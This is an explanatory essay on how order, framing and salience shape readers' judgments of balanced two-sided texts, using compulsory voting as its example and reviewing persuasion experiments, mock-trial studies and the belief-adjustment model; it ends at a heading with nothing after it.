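# Order, framing and salience effects on readers of balanced two-sided arguments

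## How a balanced text can still influence its reader

Order, framing and salience effects are changes in people's judgments caused by how information is arranged and worded, when the information itself stays the same or nearly so. Psychologists, political scientists and survey researchers study them in settings such as trials, elections, opinion polls and news reports. They are a particular problem for balanced answers, which present arguments for both sides of a question without declaring a winner. The writer leaves the decision to the reader but still has to choose which side goes first, what to call the issue, and how much space and detail each argument gets. Any of these choices may sway some readers toward one side.

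Compulsory voting makes a convenient example. Australia has required its citizens to vote since 1924, and people elsewhere still argue about whether to follow. A short balanced answer might run like this:

> Should voting be compulsory?
>
> Supporters of compulsory voting argue that it makes the electorate more representative, since rich, older and highly educated citizens vote more often than others when voting is voluntary. They see voting as a duty, like serving on a jury. They also argue that a legal requirement assures each voter that people with similar interests will vote too.
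>
> Opponents of compulsory voting argue that citizens have a right not to vote, and that staying at home can express a political view. They expect compulsion to bring in people who know little about the candidates and choose at random. They also argue that penalties fall hardest on people who already find it difficult to vote.

Each side gets 57 words, and the arguments are standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) sets out the points about representation and assurance, and credits the second to the political theorist Lisa Hill. The comparison with jury service and the worry about penalties appear in the Brookings Institution's *Lift Every Voice* (2020), a report by a working group that wants the United States to adopt compulsory voting. The opponents' other points appear in a list of arguments for and against the policy that Zuñiga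 and Poole-Dayan (2026) use to assess AI systems' answers in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*.

### Three rewrites

Suppose an editor now changes the answer in one respect at a time and keeps every argument. The first change is to swap the sides:

> Opponents of compulsory voting argue that citizens have a right not to vote, and that staying at home can itself express a political view. […]
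>
> Supporters of compulsory voting argue that it makes the electorate more representative […]

If an editor swaps the two sides' paragraphs in a balanced text without changing a word, and readers of the two versions come to different judgments, the difference is an order effect. Researchers call it primacy when it favours the side that readers meet first, and recency when it favours the side they meet last. The comparison works only if either paragraph can come first. If the second began "Opponents reply", the editor would have to rewrite it, and the versions would differ in more than order.

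Next, the editor can leave the order alone and rename the issue:

> Should voting be a universal civic duty?
>
> Supporters of universal civic duty voting argue that it makes the electorate more representative […]
>
> Opponents of universal civic duty voting argue that citizens have a right not to vote […]

The Brookings Institution report's preferred name for compulsory voting is "universal civic duty voting". This name includes one of the supporters' arguments, that voting is a duty, so when it is used throughout a balanced text, even the opponents' paragraph opens with that argument. An editor with the opposite leaning could ask "Should the state fine people who do not vote?" and refer to "supporters of fines for non-voters". A framing effect is a change in judgment that results from such a change in description.

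Framing comes in two kinds. Describing the law in terms of "civic duty" or "fines" is emphasis framing, which presents an issue through one consideration rather than another. Equivalence framing is stricter, because the two descriptions must be logically interchangeable. For example, Lindenmayer's statistical note for the Australian parliament, *2025 Australian Federal Election*, gives turnout as 90.7% of enrolled voters, and a writer could just as correctly report that 9.3% stayed away. Either figure can be worked out from the other, so a reader who reacts differently to the two is reacting to the wording. That inference is less secure with "civic duty" and "fines", since each phrase reminds the reader of something the other leaves out.

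In the last rewrite the editor makes one argument vivid, which means concrete, full of imagery or emotionally interesting, where the original was abstract. The supporters' paragraph stays as it was. The opponents' paragraph now ends:

> They also argue that penalties fall hardest on people who already find it difficult to vote. A cleaner in Sydney who works two jobs might miss polling day and get a $20 penalty notice in the mail. If she ignores it, a court can fine her up to $330, order her to pay court costs and record a criminal conviction.

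The cleaner is invented, but the penalties are real. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Non-voters* page lists the $20 penalty, and its *Failure to vote notice* (2025) lists the larger fine, the costs and the possible conviction. The passage omits how rarely non-voters are convicted. Those who give a valid and sufficient reason for not voting pay nothing, and the matter ends there. After the 2022 election, the commission issued 1,268,907 notices and courts convicted and fined 226 people, according to SBS's *This is what could happen if you didn't vote in the federal election*, or about one conviction for every 5,600 notices. A writer can therefore get every sentence right and still leave readers with an exaggerated idea of the risk.

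The argument about penalties is now more salient. Salience is an argument's prominence in a text, which depends on its place, length, wording and vividness. A salience effect is the change in readers' judgment that follows a change in that prominence. Because place affects prominence, an order effect is strictly speaking a salience effect too, but order has its own research literature and is easier to study separately. Length is harder to separate from vividness. The penalty argument takes up 16 of 114 words (14%) in the original and 55 of 153 (36%) in the rewrite. If readers of the rewrite turned against compulsory voting, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the example of the cleaner or the extra 39 words had changed their minds. A careful experimenter would compare the rewrite with a version that instead adds 39 words of plain statement on the same point.

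A short phrase can also make an argument vivid without telling a story. The philosopher Jason Brennan, who opposes compulsory voting, titled a chapter on uninformed voters "Should we force the drunk to drive?" The title presents the argument about people who choose at random, but adds the image of a car crash.

### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers cannot detect an order effect by questioning one reader, because a person who has read the supporters first cannot go back and read the opponents first with a fresh mind. Instead, they randomly assign each person one version and compare the groups' average judgments. Random assignment matters because readers differ in politics, in patience and in what they already know. With enough people, it spreads those differences about evenly over the groups, so a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the one thing the experimenter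 varied.

For order, call the two sides A and B. Some readers get A first (AB) and the others get B first (BA). Let *p* be the share of readers in a group who favour side A after reading. The order effect is then

*D* = *p*(AB) − *p*(BA)

A positive *D* means primacy, a negative *D* means recency.

As an invented example, suppose A is the case for compulsory voting, and 54% of readers favour compulsory voting after reading the supporters first, compared with 48% after reading the opponents first. Then *D* is 6 percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. The same difference is a 12.5% increase relative to 48%.

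The advantage of coming first is the same whichever side is labelled A, provided that every reader picks a side. The share favouring B is then 1 − *p*, so B's advantage from coming first is (1 − *p*(BA)) − (1 − *p*(AB)), which equals *p*(AB) − *p*(BA), the same as A's. If readers may answer "undecided", the two advantages can differ, and a study has to report results for both sides.

*D* is also a net figure. There are four possible kinds of reader: those who favour A in either order, those who favour B in either order, those who favour whichever side they read first, and those who favour whichever they read last. The first two kinds add the same amount to both groups, so they cancel out in the subtraction. *D* is therefore the share of readers who follow the first side minus the share who follow the last. A *D* of 6 points could mean that 6% of readers follow the first side and none follow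 the last, or that 20% follow the first and 14% follow the last. *D* can be zero even when order sways many readers, if equal shares are swayed in opposite directions.

Many experiments ask for a rating, say from 1 to 7, instead of a choice between two sides. Since scales differ from study to study, researchers often convert the result into a standardized difference, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. If the averages are 4.3 and 4.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When *d* is 0.2, the two groups' scores overlap almost entirely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader from the higher group would outscore a random reader from the lower one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

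Chance also affects any such estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. With 500 readers in each group, the invented effect of 6 points has an interval from roughly −0.2 to 12.2, so the experiment cannot rule out that order made no difference. With 2,000 readers in each group, the interval narrows to about 2.9 to 9.1. Detecting effects of this size takes a large experiment, so a small study that finds no effect may have missed a real one.

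The same design can test framing and vividness, but the interpretation of the result depends on whether there is a baseline. Two orders have no baseline because neither is the normal one, while a vivid passage can be compared with a plain version. The name of an issue often has no agreed baseline, so an experiment can show that "civic duty" and "fines" lead to different judgments without showing which name, if either, distorted them.

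### Balanced content and unmoved readers

A balanced text can still shift its readers' judgments, and *D* alone cannot show whether it has, because *D* compares the two orders only with each other. Suppose that 40% of people who have read nothing favour compulsory voting, compared with 50% of those who have read the answer, whichever side came first. *D* is zero, but the answer has shifted opinion by 10 points. Detecting that shift requires a third group, as a control, that reads nothing or reads about something else.

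Such a shift may be healthy, because a reader who had never come across the argument about assurance may have learned from it and changed their mind for a good reason. Shifts are concerning when the reader gains no reason to change their mind. This happens when a reader's view depends on which paragraph came first, since they read the same six arguments in either order.

That distinction is less clear for the other two rewrites. The cleaner's story gives readers information, since many will not know that a conviction is possible. The word "duty" may remind a reader of something they believe on reflection. Even order could be a hint, if readers assume that writers put the stronger case first. These effects can still be harmful, but a measured shift in readers' views is not necessarily an error.

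It is also not obvious what counts as balanced content. The list that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan use has three points for compulsory voting and four against. The sample answer has three on each side because it combines two of the opponents' points (the right not to vote, and abstention as a statement) in one sentence. It also replaces one of the supporters' points, that compulsion gets more people interested in politics, with the argument about assurance. Another writer could have divided the points differently in good faith.

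An even split of words does not match opinion on the question, either. In the survey for the Brookings Institution report, nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed mandatory participation. Among philosophers, Lever and Volacu (2018) conclude in *Should Voting Be Compulsory?* that the arguments for it generally fail, though it might be justifiable in special cases. A writer who divided the space by each side's popularity, or by its merits as Lever and Volacu judge them, would produce a rather different text. "Balanced" therefore means only that both sides get a hearing and the writer gives no verdict.

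### Why there is no neutral version

Even a writer who knows all this cannot avoid the choices. Sentences come one after another, so one side's case has to begin first. Setting the cases in two columns does not help much, because someone reading English will normally start on the left. Alternating between the sides point by point breaks up the blocks, but one side still gets the opening point and, if the sides strictly take turns and have the same number of points, the other gets the closing one.

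Neutral names are no easier to find. The Brookings Institution report offers "mandatory attendance at the polls" as well as the plainer-sounding "compulsory voting", because nobody would have to vote for any candidate. That reason has some merit, since voters can deliberately hand in an informal ballot, which does not count towards the result. In Australia's 2025 election, 5.6% of ballots for the House of Representatives were informal. But "mandatory attendance" fits badly where people vote by post. Hill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would rather have people understand the law as "a coordination necessity" than as unwelcome coercion, a description that already contains her argument. The editor could instead describe the law in full, as one under which people who neither vote nor give a valid reason owe a penalty, but this puts the penalty in the definition.

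No level of detail is neutral either. "Penalties", "a $20 penalty" and "a letter asking for $20" are all accurate, and each is a little more concrete than the one before.

### Why it matters for AI systems

AI companies have made balanced answers a policy. Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus, and to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, forbids steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting key perspectives, and on a topic like taxation it calls for pros and cons without a built-in stance. A model that follows these rules on verdicts, omissions and loaded words must still present one side first.

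A columnist who always opens with the same side affects the readers of one column. An AI system may answer the same question for a very large number of people, and if it always opens with the same side, it pushes them all in the same direction. In a hypothetical example, a million people read a model's answer on compulsory voting and *D* is only 2 points. Then 20,000 more of them end up in favour if the model always starts with the supporters than if it always starts with the opponents. No individual user could notice this, since each sees only one answer and never the same answer with the order reversed, whereas a user who gets a verdict at least knows that there is something to disagree with.

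## Experiments on whether the first or the last side wins

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Hansen Lund reported the earliest well-known experiment, in which an instructor gave college students one side of a controversial issue and then the other. The students' final opinions leaned toward the side they had met first, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". If the law held everywhere, a balanced answer on compulsory voting would help the supporters whenever it presented their side first, and *D* would always be positive.

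Psychologists generally accepted the law until 1950, when Cromwell reported recency instead. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale then repeated some of the older experiments and ran new ones, which they published in 1957 as *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. Cohen (1964) reviews the results in *The Communication*. In the most direct test of Lund's law, Hovland and Wallace Mandell gave half of their participants the arguments in favour first and the other half the arguments against first. Everyone filled in an opinion questionnaire after the first side and again after the second. Some groups showed primacy, but most showed recency.

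Hovland and Mandell could only guess why their results differed from Lund's. Lund's students may have been keener to learn what they heard first, and may have felt committed to an opinion they had already given. They were also listening to a teacher, who had more authority over them than most writers have over their readers.

Hovland's group then tested the idea about commitment. They presented one side of an issue without mentioning that another was coming, then asked half of the participants to write their opinions for publication and the other half to write them anonymously. After everyone had received the opposing side, the people who had written for publication stayed closer to the side they had heard first, but the anonymous writers did not. So giving an opinion midway isn't enough to produce primacy, and it seems to matter that other people will see the opinion. Someone who reads a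 balanced answer in private makes no public commitment between paragraphs, so this cause of primacy would be missing.

In these experiments each side usually had its own speaker or message, whereas in a balanced answer one writer presents both. Abraham Luchins, in the same 1957 volume, studied how readers respond to a single text that contradicts itself. He wrote two blocks of information about a stranger, one describing him as an introvert and the other as an extrovert, and gave them to readers in either order. Readers then picked adjectives for the person, wrote a short description of him and predicted how he would behave. The first block influenced their responses on all three tasks much more than the second.

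Luchins also reversed the effect. He warned some readers at the start that first impressions can mislead, warned others between the two blocks, and gave a third group arithmetic between the blocks. All three groups showed recency, which was strongest after the early warning and weakest after the arithmetic. The warnings therefore did not make readers weigh the two blocks equally, and an interruption without a warning was enough to produce recency.

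I would be wary of carrying this over to arguments.

Readers expect a person to have a consistent character, so they can explain away later details that conflict with earlier ones as a passing mood. They have nothing to explain away in a debate, because they expect the two sides to disagree. Norman Anderson and Alfred Barrios also found in 1961 that when people judged a series of personality descriptions, the primacy effect was strong at first but faded as they worked through the series.

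Irving Janis and Rosalind Feierabend tested something closer to a balanced answer, a pamphlet that gave arguments for and against civil defence. Readers who got the favourable arguments first were more willing to volunteer. But the pamphlet came from an authority that favoured civil defence, and its objections were minor. Janis and Feierabend reasoned that early arguments strengthen a reader's favourable attitude, which can then survive objections that are not too strong. That explanation gives little reason to expect primacy when the two cases are equally strong.

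### What a delay does

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell noticed that most earlier experimenters had presented the two sides back to back and asked for opinions straight afterwards. In 1959 they varied both the time between the two sides and the time before asking for opinions. According to LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Primacy and Recency Effects*, they used the edited transcript of a court case in which someone sought damages over a defective vaporizer. Miller and Campbell put all the material supporting the plaintiff (the person suing) in one block and all the material supporting the defendant in another. The participants were college students who knew little about the case and had no opinion on it, so earlier learning could hardly interfere.

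Some students received the plaintiff's block first and others the defendant's. The blocks came either back to back or a week apart, and the students gave their judgments either immediately after the second block or a week later. Miller and Campbell tested both orders under each of these four combinations of timing.

The side presented last had the advantage (recency) when a week separated the two blocks and judgment immediately followed the second. The side presented first had the advantage (primacy) when the blocks ran back to back and judgment came a week later. Neither position had a clear advantage in the other two combinations.

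Their explanation is that people forget fastest right after learning and more slowly as time passes. When a week separates the blocks and students judge immediately after the last one, they have had a week to forget the first block, while the last is fresh. If they wait another week before judging, they forget much of the last block but little more of the first, so the gap in memory narrows and the last side loses most of its advantage. When the blocks come back to back and students judge a week later, both blocks are about a week old and students remember them about equally well.

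Forgetting can't explain primacy, though. On this account the last side is always at least as fresh in memory as the first, so forgetting should either favour the last side or make no difference. Miller and Campbell suggested that the first side has a separate advantage, which shows only when the last side is not much fresher.

Some invented numbers show how the two forces could combine. Suppose each block takes an hour to read, and a student retains 100 units of it just after finishing, 90 an hour later, 50 after a week and 40 after two weeks. Suppose also that the first side gets a fixed bonus of 10 units.

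| Gap between sides | Wait before judgment | Memory advantage of last side | Result after the bonus | What Miller and Campbell found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 10 | Even | No clear order effect |
| None | One week | About 0 | First side ahead by 10 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 50 | Last side ahead by 40 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 10 | Even | No clear order effect |

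It was easy to choose numbers that fit, so the match does not prove the theory. The theory can still be tested, because it predicts that a longer gap between the two sides will favor the last one and a longer wait before judgment will favor the first.

The weak point in Miller and Campbell's explanation is the link between memory and opinion. If forgetting drives the effect, people should favour the side they remember better. Smith notes in the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* that memory alone turned out to predict persuasion poorly. Cohen similarly concluded from the earlier experiments that people are more likely to believe a statement that comes first, but no more likely to remember it. Miller and Campbell may be right about the timing pattern even if their explanation for it is incomplete.

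The recency effect they found depended on a week's gap between the two sides, but readers of the compulsory voting answer would see both sides within seconds. If the pattern carries over from a long transcript to 114 words, which is a considerable stretch, readers who judge immediately should show little order effect, and readers who return to the question a week later should lean toward the side they read first.

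### How much the reader thinks

Besides timing, the early experiments differed in whether the issues mattered to the participants. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, argued that the amount of thought people give to the arguments, which psychologists call elaboration, determines which order effect appears. In two experiments, they varied the order of two opposing messages and the topic's personal relevance. Researchers commonly vary relevance by telling some students that a proposed rule would apply to them and others that it would apply only elsewhere.

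Haugtvedt and Wegener found that the first side was more persuasive (primacy) when conditions encouraged people to think hard about the messages, and the last side was more persuasive (recency) when conditions did not. One plausible explanation is that people who think hard about the opening case form a definite opinion and judge the opposing case by it, while people who think little form no such opinion and go with what they heard most recently.

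This would help explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Suppose *D* is +6 points among readers who care about compulsory voting and −6 points among readers who don't. An experimenter who recruits equal numbers of both will find a *D* of zero, and one who recruits mostly one kind will find primacy or recency, depending on which kind. Haugtvedt and Wegener argued that their account fits the older results, but their own two experiments are better evidence because it is easier to fit known results than to predict new ones.

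*Making judgments in a two-sequence cue environment* (2009) supports the same conclusion with a study of consumers who saw a strong and a weak cue to a product's quality. They normally rated the product higher when the strong cue came first, but distracted consumers rated it higher when the strong cue came last. Distraction seemed to stop people from mentally rehearsing the first cue, so they recalled it less well. Both cues concerned one product, so the study did not test opposing sides, but it suggests that people must make some mental effort for the first item to keep its advantage.

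Richard Petty, Zakary Tormala and colleagues reported in 2001 that this rule depends on how the arguments are grouped. They gave students arguments for and against an exam policy, either clearly separated into two groups or run together. When the arguments were separated, students who enjoy thinking showed primacy and those who don't showed recency, much as Haugtvedt and Wegener would expect. When the arguments ran together, the pattern reversed. A balanced text with one labelled paragraph per side separates the arguments. A writer who instead blends the two sides to avoid primacy among attentive readers may produce recency.

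The evidence also conflicts on whether careful thought creates or removes order effects. Smith's entry describes work by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which both primacy and recency shrank as people became more motivated to consider all the information, for example because they were personally responsible for a decision. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that motivated readers favour the first side. Perhaps the two lines of research involve different motives. A reader who cares about an issue may be eager to form an opinion early, whereas someone who expects to justify a decision has a reason to wait. If this guess is right, knowing that readers are thinking harder is not enough to predict an order effect.

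### What readers take the order to mean

Order effects can also arise because readers know that writers choose an order for a reason, not only because readers forget, rehearse or lose interest. Igou and Bless (2003), in *Inferring the importance of arguments*, proposed that readers expect a communicator to put the important arguments in a particular place, and give extra weight to whatever they find there. This produces primacy if they expect the important points at the start, and recency if they expect the writer to build up to them.

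Igou and Bless ran three studies with one-sided and two-sided texts. Arguments had the most influence when they appeared where participants expected the most important ones. When the researchers gave participants less reason to apply those expectations, the order effects disappeared.

That last result is the most informative. If order worked only through memory or attention, the effect should have persisted even when readers thought the order meant nothing, but in these studies it disappeared. The result also makes the effect look less like a mistake. Readers who assume that the writer put the better case first are following a sensible rule of conversation, and they go wrong only if the writer chose the order by habit or at random.

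The same idea could explain some of the inconsistency between experiments, since readers may have different expectations of a news story, which usually opens with the main point, and a speech, which often ends with it. Researchers can't tell which expectation a given group of readers holds just by comparing the two orders.

### Evidence in mock trials

Trials are a natural place to look for order effects because each side presents its case in turn before someone decides. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) tells advocates that the power of ordering "should be beyond question", but adds that what comes first at trial may not always determine the outcome.

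Some of what lawyers believe about order has little evidence to support it. American trial lawyers often quote a statistic that 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements. Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*, traced it to a 1985 article by Donald Vinson, who was summarising his firm's work with simulated trials and interviews. A leading expert on juries had never been able to find a published study supporting the figure. It could not have come from polling jurors during real trials, since courts do not allow that, and it does not account for the effect of deliberation. Even if it were true, it would not show primacy, because jurors usually hear opening statements from both sides and an early decision could favour either.

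Mock trials are better evidence, because experimenters can change the order without changing the case, but they have not settled the matter either. Lawson (1968) reviewed the persuasion experiments for lawyers in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion*, and accepted that primacy occurs only under certain conditions but still held that the first of two equal messages usually persuades more. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker later claimed the opposite, that recency occurs throughout criminal proceedings. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that earlier experiments did not reproduce the structure of a trial well enough, and found primacy in a more realistic mock trial.

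More recent experiments tend to show recency effects. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 407 law students a description of a murder case, followed by incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. They had predicted that early evidence would weigh most in the students' ratings of the suspect's guilt, but late evidence did. This result is somewhat more convincing than a confirmed prediction would be, because the researchers had no reason to look for it.

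The sample of 407 people was moderate in size. An even split between two orders would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.19 around a standardized difference, so an effect of 0.2, which is small by convention, would be barely distinguishable from zero. Using more than two orders would make each comparison even less precise.

*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021) reports four studies of homicide trials. In the first three, participants read two strong and two weak pieces of evidence in different orders and gave a verdict. They convicted more often when the last piece was strong than when it was weak. The fingerprints were strong evidence and the DNA was weak in the first two studies, and the researchers reversed this in the third, so the result did not depend on participants trusting one type of evidence. The fourth study tested again for a primacy effect, using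 a different case and six pieces of evidence, but none appeared.

These studies varied the position of strong and weak evidence, not the order of prosecution and defence, so they bear more on whether a speaker should save the best argument for last than on which side should go first. They suggest that the final argument in a balanced text may matter more than its position in a side's list would indicate, but they cannot show that the side that goes last wins.

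Recency in mock trials also seems at odds with Miller and Campbell's finding of no clear effect when people read both sides together and judge immediately. One possible reason is that a criminal case comes in separate pieces, and readers may revise their estimate of guilt after each one. The belief-adjustment model, explained in the next section, predicts recency in that situation.

### When the last side gets to reply

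In all of these comparisons, it matters whether the last side makes its own case or answers the first. An experimenter can swap the order of two independent cases, but cannot put a rebuttal before the argument it answers. If whichever side comes last replies to the other, the result mixes the effect of position with the effect of rebutting.

A little algebra shows how misleading the mixture can be. Take two independent cases with an order effect of *D*, and suppose that a reply moves opinion by *r* percentage points toward the side that makes it. When B comes last and replies, support for A falls to *p*(AB) − *r*. When A comes last and replies, support for A rises to *p*(BA) + *r*. The measured difference is now

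(*p*(AB) − *r*) − (*p*(BA) + *r*) = *D* − 2*r*

If *D* is 4 points and a reply is worth 5, the experimenter measures −6 and reports recency, even though coming first was an advantage. To avoid this, an experimenter can leave out replies or include both sides' replies in both orders. Miller and Campbell's blocks don't have this problem, because students read any answers to the defendant's evidence in the plaintiff's block whichever block came first.

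In most American courts the prosecution gives the first closing argument, the defence follows, and the prosecution then gives a rebuttal. The prosecution therefore has the first word, the last word, an extra turn and a chance to reply, and nobody can tell from real verdicts which of these helped. Mitchell cites surveys in which jurors said whether a closing argument had changed their opinion. In one, 14% credited the prosecution and 10% the defence, while in others the figures were 5% and 7%. The side credited more often differed between surveys, and jurors may not know what changed their minds.

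A side that goes first can try to answer objections in advance, and there is some evidence that this helps. In a 1953 experiment by Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, people heard a talk arguing that Russia would be unable to produce atomic bombs for many years. Some heard a version that included opposing arguments. A week later, half of the participants heard a counterargument, and it had less effect on those who had already heard the opposing arguments. Prosecutors have limited scope to do this at trial. Mitchell explains that a prosecutor can address a weakness in a witness's account early but may not refer to evidence the defence might present, since the defendant need not present any. Someone writing a balanced text knows both cases from the start and can have either side answer the other. If only the last side does so, it has an advantage besides going last.

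### Predicting the effect for a given reader

The experiments allow some rough predictions about the compulsory voting answer. An attentive reader whose own country is considering the policy, and who sees the two cases in separate paragraphs, will probably lean toward the first case, if order matters at all. The lean may be clearer a week later. Someone who skims the answer while doing something else is more likely to lean toward the last case. A reader who revises their opinion after each argument, as mock jurors may do with evidence, could also favour the last case, even if they read attentively.

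The predictions conflict when, for example, a person skims the answer and gives an opinion a week later, because low attention favours the last paragraph and the delay favours the first. Haugtvedt and Wegener varied relevance, and Miller and Campbell varied time, but neither pair varied both, so their experiments do not show which effect would be stronger.

Some of these conditions are better established than others. The safest conclusion is that there is no general law of primacy, because several groups of researchers have found effects in each direction. The recency effect after a long gap between the sides has a clear rationale, but it hardly applies to a text that people read in one go. The role of attention is more relevant, but the evidence for it is weaker, because the layout of the arguments can reverse it and accountability seems to weaken order effects in general.

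There seems to be no meta-analysis of the experiments on opposing messages and no very large replication of the classic designs, so there is no trustworthy average for *D*.

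## How order enters a judgment, step by step

A reader of a two-sided text judges how strong each argument is and combines that judgment with what they already think. Order could affect either step, and theories of order effects differ mainly over which step it affects and how.

### A benchmark in which order cannot matter

Probability theory provides a standard for combining evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a factual claim from the voting debate is 50% likely to be true, namely that compulsory voting would narrow the turnout gap between rich and poor in a certain country. Her odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, are 1. She then learns of a study whose results are four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by this number, called the likelihood ratio, which raises her odds to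 4 and her belief to 80%. A second study with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 brings her odds back to 1 and her belief back to 50%. If she had read the second study first, her belief would have dropped to 20% and then returned to 50%.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. The first study adds 1.39 to the log-odds and the second subtracts 1.39, so the total is the same in either order.

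The simple sum assumes that each study has a fixed strength and that the two are conditionally independent: once we know whether the claim is true, learning one result doesn't change how likely the other is. If two favourable studies used some of the same data, each might have a ratio of 4 alone, but the two together might have a ratio of only 6. Whichever the reader saw first would then count for 4 and the other for 1.5. The combined ratio would be 6 in either order, so overlapping evidence does not justify an order effect.

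Real judgments can fail this test. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) describes an experiment in which Bergus and colleagues asked 315 physicians how likely it was that a patient had an infection. The average estimate began at 0.67. Among physicians who saw her history and physical examination first, it rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after the laboratory results. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44, then rose to 0.59 after the history and examination. The difference came mainly from the laboratory results, which divided the odds implied by these averages by 2.6 when they came first and by 3.4 when they came last. The history and examination multiplied the odds by 1.7 or 1.8 in either position.

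Likelihood ratios do not strictly apply to whether voting *should* be compulsory, because that is not a factual claim with a probability. Consistency still requires readers to reach the same conclusion in either order if the arguments have the same force in both.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the best-known model of how people depart from the benchmark in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person starts from a current belief and adjusts it for each new item:

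*S*(*k*) = *S*(*k* − 1) + *w*(*k*) × [*s*(*x*(*k*)) − *R*]

- *S*(*k*) is the strength of the belief after item number *k*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *S*(*k* − 1) is its strength just before. The starting belief is *S*(0).
- *x*(*k*) is the item itself, and *s*(*x*(*k*)) is the person's own assessment of it.
- *R* is the reference point with which the person compares the item.
- *w*(*k*) is the weight of the adjustment.

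The order effect comes from the weight, *w*(*k*). For favourable items, *w*(*k*) is proportional to 1 − *S*(*k* − 1), the distance between the current belief and its maximum of 1. For unfavourable items, it is proportional to *S*(*k* − 1), the current belief. Each kind of item has its own constant of proportionality, between 0 and 1, which represents the person's sensitivity to it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) write in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a stronger belief loses more to negative information and gains less from positive information. An opposing argument therefore lowers belief more when a supporting argument has already raised it.

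The reference point, *R*, depends on how the person treats each item. In evaluation mode, they treat it as counting for or against a claim, so *R* is 0 and *s* runs from −1 to +1. In estimation mode, they treat it as indicating a position on the scale, so *R* is the current belief and *s* runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a reader in evaluation mode starts at 0.5 and reads one argument worth +0.6 and another worth −0.6, with full sensitivity to both. If the favourable argument comes first, its weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to 0.8. The unfavourable argument then has a weight of 0.8, so belief falls by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to 0.32. The table also shows the opposite order, and the same reader with half the sensitivity.

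| Sensitivity | Order | Start | After first argument | After second argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | For, against | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Full | Against, for | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Half | For, against | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.455 |
| Half | Against, for | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.545 |

The last argument wins each time, but halving the sensitivity cuts the gap between the orders from 0.36 to 0.09, a quarter of its size. Some algebra explains why. Let *f* be the fraction of the remaining distance to 1 that the favourable argument covers, and *g* the fraction of current belief that the unfavourable argument removes. The final beliefs are

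For, then against: (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*)*S*(0) + *f*(1 − *g*)

Against, then for: (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*)*S*(0) + *f*

The difference is *f* × *g*, which does not depend on the starting belief. In this version of the model, a committed supporter and a committed opponent who rate the arguments alike would therefore show equally large order effects. That is hard to believe of people with firm opinions, and the model can account for them only by assigning them a lower sensitivity.

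The formula can also be used to compare layouts. Suppose each of the six arguments in the compulsory voting answer has an *f* or *g* of 0.2. A reader who starts at 0.5 ends at 0.38 after three arguments for and then three against, and at 0.62 after the opposite order. If the two sides alternate, the reader ends at 0.46 when an argument for comes first and 0.54 when an argument against does. Alternating cuts the gap between the two orders by about two-thirds but doesn't eliminate it, because one side's argument still comes last.

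When every item points the same way, the model predicts no order effect in evaluation mode. Two favourable arguments each remove a fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and the result is the same in either order. The model does predict an order effect in estimation mode. If a reader at 0.5 meets items that indicate 0.9 and then 0.6, belief rises to 0.7 and falls back to 0.63. In the opposite order, it rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. A weak argument in favour can thus lower a reader's belief if it follows a strong one, but only if the reader is estimating a position rather than adding up evidence for a side.

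### Judging only at the end

So far the reader has revised their belief after each argument, which Hogarth and Einhorn call step-by-step judgment. In end-of-sequence judgment, people take in all the arguments before giving an opinion. In the model, they then form a starting position, which the first argument tends to shape, and adjust it once for all the others combined. Each later argument no longer gains extra weight by contrasting with the current belief, so the first argument keeps its advantage.

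A single adjustment requires the person to hold all the material in mind. If the material is complex, Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to save effort by revising as they go, even when nobody asks for an opinion until the end. In a long series, they expected people to tire and become less sensitive to each new item, which favours the first ones. The model's predictions for mixed evidence are therefore:

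| Material | Opinion after each item | Opinion only at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long, simple or complex | Shift toward primacy | Shift toward primacy |

Six one-sentence arguments about voting are probably short and simple, so someone who reads them all before judging should lean toward the side that came first. Several paragraphs per side on an unfamiliar question, such as how to regulate a new medical technology, would more likely count as complex and favour the last side. However, experimenters control only when readers report an opinion, so a reader who silently reacts to each sentence is judging step by step even if the questionnaire asks for an opinion only at the end.

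### How the predictions hold up

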